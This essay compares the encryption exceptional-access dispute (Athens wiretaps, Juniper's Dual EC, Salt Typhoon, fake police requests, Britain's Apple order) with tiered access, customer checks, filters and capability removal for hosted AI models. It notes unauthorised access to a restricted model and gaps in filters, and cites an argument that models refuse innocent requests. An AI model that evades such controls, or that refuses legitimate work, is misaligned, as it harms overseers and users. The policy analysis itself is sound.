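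In *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, Varia (2018) argued for more technical work on exceptional-access systems. Susan Landau, a co-author of "Keys under doormats", replied in Lawfare that Varia had not dealt with the underlying security risks.

A design by the computer scientist Stefan Savage makes the police keep a phone for hours or days before they can unlock it. This rules out remote searches and makes a quick, secret search at a border difficult. The design needs special hardware, so it would spread slowly, and it wouldn't help the police read files the owner has encrypted separately.

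"Judge, Jury & Encryptioner" would also require strangers to cooperate before the police could open a phone. When someone sets up a phone, it secretly picks several other people's phones at random, without learning whose they are. To open the phone later, the police must first persuade a group of "custodians", such as courts, universities and civil rights organisations, to help identify those phones. Officers must then find the phones in person and get enough of their owners to approve the request.

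No single organisation can open a phone under this system, and a hacker can't easily steal the ability to send officers to dozens of addresses. The public would probably notice if the police used it often. It therefore addresses the problems of concentrated targets and secret abuse much better than CLEAR does. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler acknowledge that it needs secure hardware and a country with institutions that people trust, and that it raises new questions about jurisdiction. It would also be least useful to the police in an emergency, because tracking down strangers takes time.

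None of these designs stops a criminal from adding another layer of encryption or switching to a product without exceptional access. The *Open Letter to GCHQ* predicted that criminals would move to other products, leaving ordinary users with weaker security. But Levy and Robinson did not expect criminals simply to leave services that almost everyone uses. They may be right about careless criminals, who are probably a large group, but an organised gang or a foreign spy has much more reason to switch.

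## What happened where exceptional access was built?

Governments have never deployed exceptional access on the scale that "Keys under doormats" warned about. The closest evidence comes from four kinds of access that did exist: wiretap features in telephone networks, a suspicious random-number generator, a fast way for police to get customer data in an emergency, and the keys that Apple holds to most iCloud accounts. Outsiders have abused the first three, but there is no public sign that anyone has stolen Apple's keys.

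### The Athens phone taps

Many telephone exchanges have a lawful-interception feature, which copies a suspect's calls to the police when the law allows it. From about August 2004 to March 2005, somebody used parts of this feature to tap more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. The targets included the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and senior defence and foreign ministry officials.

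Ericsson made the exchanges. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Greek wiretapping scandal revisited* (2009), basic elements of the interception software came preinstalled, but operators had to pay Ericsson millions to use it. Vodafone had not bought the full product, so nobody was using the feature legitimately. Vodafone also lacked the management software that would normally have recorded each tap. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* explains that the intruders' hidden program used the dormant capability.

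Ericsson found the program while investigating why some text messages weren't arriving. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens affair*, criticise Vodafone for removing it immediately, which warned the culprits before anyone could trace them. Vodafone also mishandled important log files and later paid a fine of €76 million. The public did not hear about the taps until February 2006, almost a year after they ended.

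It is still unclear who was responsible. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought outsiders might have broken in, or that an insider might have helped them. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former employee of the US embassy, but no court has publicly established who did it. Vodafone and Ericsson disagreed about whether Vodafone had known that the interception software was there.

Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that interception features attract abuse, and Bellovin also stressed the need for good logs. That seems right, but the attackers probably didn't need the feature. They could secretly rewrite an exchange's software, so they might have written their own tapping code, though using Ericsson's presumably saved them a lot of work.

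### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls let a company's offices exchange encrypted data over the internet. Encryption needs random numbers, and an eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can often work out the keys. As CIO explains, from 2008 the firewalls included a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted as a US standard.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Leaving out some details, it publishes sQ as its random output and uses sP to make the next secret number. Suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

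d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

so that person can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows. Finding d from P and Q alone is practically impossible, but whoever chooses the points can arrange to know it. In theory this is an ideal form of exceptional access, because only one party can use it. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA knew d for the standard's points, though the agency has never confirmed this.

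Juniper said it had chosen its own Q and passed the output through a second generator, which should have made Dual EC harmless. But a programming error prevented the second generator from running. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another value. If they knew the matching d, as seems likely, they could read traffic they had recorded from affected firewalls. Juniper announced the problem in December 2015, after reviewing its own code.

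*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* also describes a separate flaw that the intruders added, which gave them remote control of the devices. Nobody has published evidence of whose traffic the intruders read, and reading recorded traffic leaves no trace on the firewall. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders worked for the Chinese government and that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to adopt Dual EC.

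Juniper's firewalls offer some evidence that a product designed to be opened with one secret may need only a very small change to open for somebody else, and that this change can be hard to spot. The case is an imperfect test of official access, because it isn't certain that any government could use the original Q. People who could edit Juniper's code might also have weakened the encryption in some other way.

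### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 US law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap them. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into many of these companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major US providers, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump.

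In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that the group had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The copied information might reveal to a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching. In a 2025 advisory, the United States and its allies traced related activity back to at least 2021, so some of the intrusions may have gone unnoticed for years.

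The two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used those systems to start their own taps. Telephone companies also keep call records for billing, so the hackers could have stolen many of them even without the 1994 law.

The networks had other weaknesses. Gallagher describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and withheld from the public for four years, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them. One was in SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to communicate. Former officials said the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in. Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing the report in 2022 would have given Congress time to prevent the intrusions by setting security standards. Better standards might well have helped, but fixing SS7 alone would not have kept the hackers out.

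Later findings made the campaign look larger. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the group compromised hundreds of companies. T-Mobile escaped most of the damage because it noticed the intrusion early, and four of its staff then cut the cable to a compromised system.

In August 2026, a US House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies still had equipment and network connections in the United States, despite earlier restrictions. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks appeared on routes to the Salt Typhoon hackers' servers. This is fairly weak evidence that its owner helped the hackers, because internet traffic passes through many networks whose owners don't know its purpose. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report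 politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who reject the claims.

Hackers have also reached the police side of the system. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network that it uses to manage wiretaps. According to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), the network held data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation. CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident* reports that suspected Chinese hackers got in through a third party. Officials have not publicly tied the hackers to Salt Typhoon or said that the hackers could start wiretaps. But the breach is good evidence that hackers can reach the data a telephone company gives the police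 even if the company protects its own systems well.

### Criminals who posed as police

US law lets a company give police some customer data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. This helps police find a kidnapped child or a person threatening suicide when waiting for a judge could be fatal. It also gives criminals a reason to impersonate police.

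Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses the year before to people who forged emergency requests from law enforcement. Researchers suspected that some of them were teenagers. In a case that US prosecutors announced in 2023, one member of an extortion group posed as a Bangladeshi police officer and obtained a user's contact details from a social media company. Another member used a real officer's stolen password to enter a US law enforcement portal. Both later pleaded guilty.

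The FBI warned in November 2024 that criminals were increasingly advertising help with fake emergency requests, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many succeed. Meta received about 21,700 emergency requests in the first half of 2021 and provided some data in response to 77 percent of them. If only one in a thousand of the requests it granted had been fake, about 17 people would have had their data exposed in six months.

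These requests closely match the 1997 prediction that companies under pressure to answer quickly would struggle to recognise real officers. They did less harm than a leak of decryption keys would, because each request exposed a few people's account details rather than everybody's messages. Companies can reduce the fraud by calling the police force back or accepting requests only through a verified portal. But someone with a stolen password can still get into a portal, and every extra check delays the response to genuine emergencies.

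### Britain's order to Apple

By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to the photos, notes and phone backups people store in iCloud, so it can give readable copies to the police when the law requires. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting, keeps the keys to most of this data only on the user's devices.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read such data. The order was a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the means to help investigators. According to the summary of the report in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), Britain demanded a blanket capability that also covered users in other countries, including the United States.

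Later that month Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain, and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. The change affects ten kinds of data, including backups and photos. Apple says iMessage remains end-to-end encrypted. It still offers ADP everywhere else, so withdrawing it from Britain could not satisfy a demand for access to everybody's data.

The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, warned of a "clear and egregious violation of Americans' privacy", and announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The next month Britain issued a second order covering only British users, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says the tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge because of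 a "change in circumstances". Apple filed a new one in 2026.

British ministers refused for almost two years to confirm that they had given Apple any notice. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed it, rejecting the government's argument that doing so would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the order. Those briefings make the government's argument hard to defend.

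The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One question is whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom. As of 21 November, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on ADP, and Apple had not given existing users a deadline for turning it off, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

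Like the FBI, the British government compares such access to a court-approved search of a home. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". That description is reasonable for ordinary iCloud accounts, whose keys Apple already holds, but misleading for accounts with ADP, because Apple would have to regain an ability it deliberately gave up.

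There is no public evidence that anyone has misused access under the order, so the case doesn't show that such access leaks. It is much stronger evidence of the jurisdiction problem. By most accounts, a British order would have weakened the protection of people who had no vote in Britain and could not have known about the order. Americans seem to have escaped this because their government had enough influence to object, which a smaller country's government might not have had.

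### The record of lawful interception

Courts have relied on wiretaps for decades, mostly without public scandal. Congress set the main American rules in 1968, requiring police to get a judge's approval for each tap in a criminal investigation. The US courts' annual reports show 3,225 authorised wiretaps in 2019 and 2,377 in 2020. Drug investigations account for a large share. The totals exclude foreign intelligence surveillance and the far more common demands for stored data.

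Tens of thousands of wiretaps have been authorised since the 1994 law. A wiretap can capture a conspiracy as it happens, which is often impossible with records or witnesses alone. The police would have lost evidence if telephone companies had been unable to help them.

Some authorised people have abused their access. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s phones, with the attorney general's approval, and used its surveillance to try to discredit him. A Brooklyn prosecutor went to prison in 2018 after forging judges' signatures to wiretap a police detective and a colleague for more than a year. The NSA told Congress in 2013 that it had found 12 cases of deliberate misuse of its foreign surveillance powers over the previous decade.

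These numbers are small compared with the amount of lawful surveillance, but nobody knows the true rate of abuse. The courts' reports count approved taps, so an illegal tap appears in them only if somebody used a forged order and it was accepted as real. Dividing known abuses by the number of orders also misses the worst failures. The Athens taps involved no court orders, and one intrusion into a telephone company can expose millions of customers.

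Publicised failures are a biased sample. Journalists rarely write about an exchange whose interception feature has worked properly for 20 years, so a list of scandals makes such systems look less safe than they are. But the most successful intrusions also stay out of the news, which has the opposite effect. The Athens taps came to light because text messages failed, and Juniper's altered constant survived for about three years before a code review found it. Prevelakis and Spinellis call major network break-ins "exceedingly uncommon" but also very hard to investigate, which is a reason to doubt that they are so uncommon. To get a better estimate, governments could let independent auditors inspect a random selection of interception systems and publish how many had problems, even if none did.

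## Which lessons of exceptional access carry over to AI?

Exceptional access lets the police read data that only a phone's owner, or the people in a conversation, could read before. To provide it, a company has to change a product that all its customers use, so a mistake can expose people whom nobody suspects of anything. A hosted AI model, by contrast, is closed to everyone outside the company until the developer gives them access. The developer can let a bank use Mythos without changing what other people use.

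Opponents of exceptional access could recommend not building it, because a phone without it is safer and works just as well. With AI, however, the dangerous capability is already in the model. The developer could keep such models to itself or not train them at all, but defenders would then lose most of the benefit.

An AI provider also keeps much more control after granting access. Police with a decryption key can read recorded messages on their own computers, where the messaging company can't see what they are doing. An AI provider runs every request on its own servers, so it can log requests, limit how many a user sends and close the account.

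Hosted AI does only moderately well by the standards that Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler set for unlocking phones. They want officers to prove they are authorised, to have the phone in their possession, and to use up some limited resource on each phone. They also want the public to know when phones are unlocked, so that overuse has political consequences. An AI provider can check authorisation and cap each account's use. But someone with a stolen password can use a model from anywhere, and the logs belong to the provider, so the public may learn about misuse only if the provider discloses it.

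Judging purpose is harder for an AI provider. A decryption key works the same way whatever the reason for using it, and a judge has normally decided beforehand whether the police should read the message. An AI provider has to judge the purpose of a request itself, often within seconds. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model lacks the context to make this judgment, so it will both miss misuse and refuse innocent requests.

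Exceptional access and AI access also raise different problems even when they work as intended. Some cryptographers are trying to design exceptional access that wouldn't weaken anyone's security. Monteiro (2026) argues in *Security Is Not Enough* that even their success wouldn't settle the matter, because security doesn't fully capture what is at stake for privacy. A perfectly secure AI access programme would also raise some privacy questions because of its identity checks and logs, but the main complaint would probably come from the people it turned away.

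### Who has made the comparison

People have compared several different AI controls with the encryption dispute. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* likened kill switches in AI chips to the Clipper chip because both create single points of failure. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replied that the bill it supports, which would make companies verify where advanced chips are, explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches. Checking where a chip is does little to help decide who should use a model.

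Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Galligan argues in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* that removing a model's guardrails for one customer is like putting a backdoor in a cipher, because other people can then copy the exception, steal it or demand it for themselves. Galligan concedes that encryption is exact while AI guardrails are fuzzy, but thinks the fuzziness makes exceptions multiply faster.

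Anthropic has since given many customers a model with some of its filters lifted, which is a partial test of Galligan's prediction. Outsiders did get into Mythos Preview, and governments did demand a say. But there is no public evidence that anyone has copied the model itself.

Other writers compare AI controls with the old export controls on encryption, the part of the dispute in which the US government tried to withhold strong encryption, a dual-use capability, from foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say the controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and they see the same problem with open-weight models. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, note that the government even opened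 a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software.

Exceptional access is a better precedent than export controls for what happens once a few people get special treatment, but export controls are probably the better precedent for how long anyone can withhold a capability.

### Five lessons and four measures

Most of these comparisons treat AI controls as a single thing, but a lesson that holds for customer checks may not hold for a model that never learned the capability. Five lessons from the encryption dispute seem worth applying to each measure separately:

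- **No mechanism recognises good intent.** Companies gave customer data to criminals who posed as police.
- **Stored power attracts thieves.** Salt Typhoon's hackers copied information that police had requested under court orders.
- **Complexity breeds flaws.** A programming error disabled a safeguard in Juniper's firewalls.
- **Every government will want a say.** Britain reportedly demanded access to Apple accounts in other countries.
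- **Exceptions tend to widen.** US officials wanted access to telephone calls in 1993 and to stored files as well by 1997.

The verdicts in the table are inferences from such cases and from the record of AI safeguards so far. Nobody has tested them directly.

| Lesson | Structured access | KYC checks | Filters | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism recognises good intent | Applies: the server answers anyone with a working account | Partly applies: documents show who people are, not what they plan | Applies: identical requests can have opposite purposes | Doesn't apply: no user gets the capability |
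| Stored power attracts thieves | Applies: one company holds the weights | Applies: approved accounts and customer records are both worth stealing | Barely applies: a stolen filter gives a thief no new capability | Reversed: stolen weights are worth less, if the removal holds |
| Complexity breeds flaws | Applies: every supplier and setting adds a possible way in | Partly applies: one mistake usually admits one customer | Partly applies: filters have gaps, but the provider can fix them for everyone at once | Partly applies: it is hard to confirm that nothing remains |
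| Every government will want a say | Applies strongly: one order can cut off every user | Applies: a government can decide who qualifies | Applies: a government can demand stricter or looser blocks | Partly applies: a government can't use what the model lacks, but can demand a fuller version |
| Exceptions tend to widen | Applies, partly by design: more defenders get access over time | Applies: checks can spread to more users | Barely applies: public blocks have mostly narrowed since June | Applies only if a full version exists |

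### The closest calls

It is hard to say how far the lesson about intent applies to KYC checks. Wybitul argues that these checks supply "hard-to-fabricate real-world context", which is more than a decryption key provides. But approval for an access programme is much broader than a warrant, which concerns a particular investigation. An approved user can ask for help with new projects for as long as the approval lasts.

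A provider could come closer to a warrant by approving jobs as well as people. A penetration tester might submit a client's signed permission, and the model would help only with that client's systems until the contract ended. Anthropic already goes partway by requiring separate approval for client work. Some people would forge the permission, but the provider could check with the client, and each forgery would help against only one target. This wouldn't work for free software, because nobody needs permission to look for flaws in it.

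Model weights are a concentrated target, as escrowed keys were, but they take much longer to steal. A decryption key takes up a few thousand bytes at most, so a thief can copy it almost instantly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Woodward and Rogoyski, would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per weight. Copying that at 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours, which leaves some time to notice the theft.

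A provider's records may be easier to steal than its weights. Abelson and colleagues mention Chinese agents who hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the United States was watching. Thirty days of defenders' conversations with Mythos would probably describe many unpatched flaws. Those records could be more useful to a thief than a Mythos account, because the defenders would already have found the flaws. Letting customers store their own records avoids keeping them all in one place, but some customers will protect them less well than Anthropic would.

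The lesson about complexity applies differently to AI filters. An access feature adds complexity to an encryption system, and a company can avoid the resulting flaws by leaving the feature out. Leaving out an AI filter would only make misuse easier, because the filter is itself the safeguard. Filters are also easier to test than access features. The police would normally use an access feature in secret, while Fable's filters run on everybody's requests and Anthropic pays people to look for gaps in them.

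Removing a capability can also add complexity if the provider wants to be able to switch it back on. With four removable modules, GRAM has 16 possible settings, and switching on the wrong module could give the public a capability meant for virologists. Training a model without the capability avoids this risk, but then virologists can't use it either.

The encryption dispute's clearest warning is about government influence. Abelson and colleagues worried that every government would demand its own access. AI adds a further problem, because the developer's home government can also keep other countries out. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Such controls are best suited to a model's weights, but a rule about weights would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them.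 US export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software either, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that.

Woodward and Rogoyski call this a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". A government can end access to a running service within days and then restore it only to countries that accept its conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS. Because the United States could deny the GPS signal in a crisis, Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Allies already had some reason to worry before June. Leicht writes in *Cut Off* that allied governments found only US corporations on the first list of privileged Mythos partners.

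Published rules would help with this. They wouldn't stop governments from wanting control, but they would let companies and allied countries see what they had to do to get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It points out that the European Union's AI Act gives regulators published powers to examine models, while the American executive order of June relies on a classified threshold.

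The lesson that exceptions widen is the weakest of the five, because widening isn't always clearly bad. In the encryption dispute, wider access for the police generally meant less security for everyone else. Anthropic meant to widen access to Mythos, since defenders must find flaws before they can fix them. If a programme expands no faster than rivals catch up, it probably gives attackers fairly little they wouldn't soon have anyway.

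Restrictions can widen too, which seems more worrying. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about keeping capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even ordinary API access to capable ones. They ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop. The request is reasonable, though the encryption controls are evidence that governments sometimes back down.

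### Is the comparison too pessimistic or too optimistic?

A supporter of tiered access could say the comparison is too pessimistic because a provider can take access back. Juniper's customers ran altered firewall software for about three years before anyone found the change, whereas Anthropic deployed a new classifier for every Fable 5 user within three weeks of Amazon's report. Someone who steals an escrow key may also be able to read years of old messages, while an attacker whose account is closed gets no further help through that account.

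This argument is strong for harms that require many requests, but much weaker when one answer is enough, because closing an account doesn't take back a working exploit. The argument also depends on how quickly the provider notices misuse, and the group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly had access for two weeks.

There is also a strong argument that the comparison is too optimistic. A company that loses an escrow key can at least issue new keys and protect future messages, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. This argument applies to a hosted model however carefully the provider chooses its customers.

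Attackers may not need to steal an AI capability, though, because other people can develop it independently. A private message, by contrast, exists in only a few places, so a thief has to break into one of them or get the key. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla argues in the Transformer article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control only works on "something that lives in one place". It can delay access, but the capabilities of Mythos are increasingly available elsewhere.

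Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote "Keys under doormats", similarly thinks a ban can delay the problem with AI for only a short while. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a company in Prague that reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller model and more sophisticated supporting software. The result covers only a few abilities, so it is better evidence that some of the gap can close quickly than that all of it can.

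Eric Rescorla has made much the same point about exceptional access and AI. At a National Academies workshop in 2016, Rescorla said that open-source software would make exceptional access very hard to enforce. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) called guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models but said that sophisticated users can turn to open ones.

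Open models also limit how long stolen weights stay valuable. A stolen message can stay sensitive for decades, but a stolen model loses its advantage once somebody publishes a comparable one, perhaps within a year. Defenders can use that time to patch software, but they can do much less to protect against biological threats, and once the comparable model is published, many more people will have the same dangerous help.
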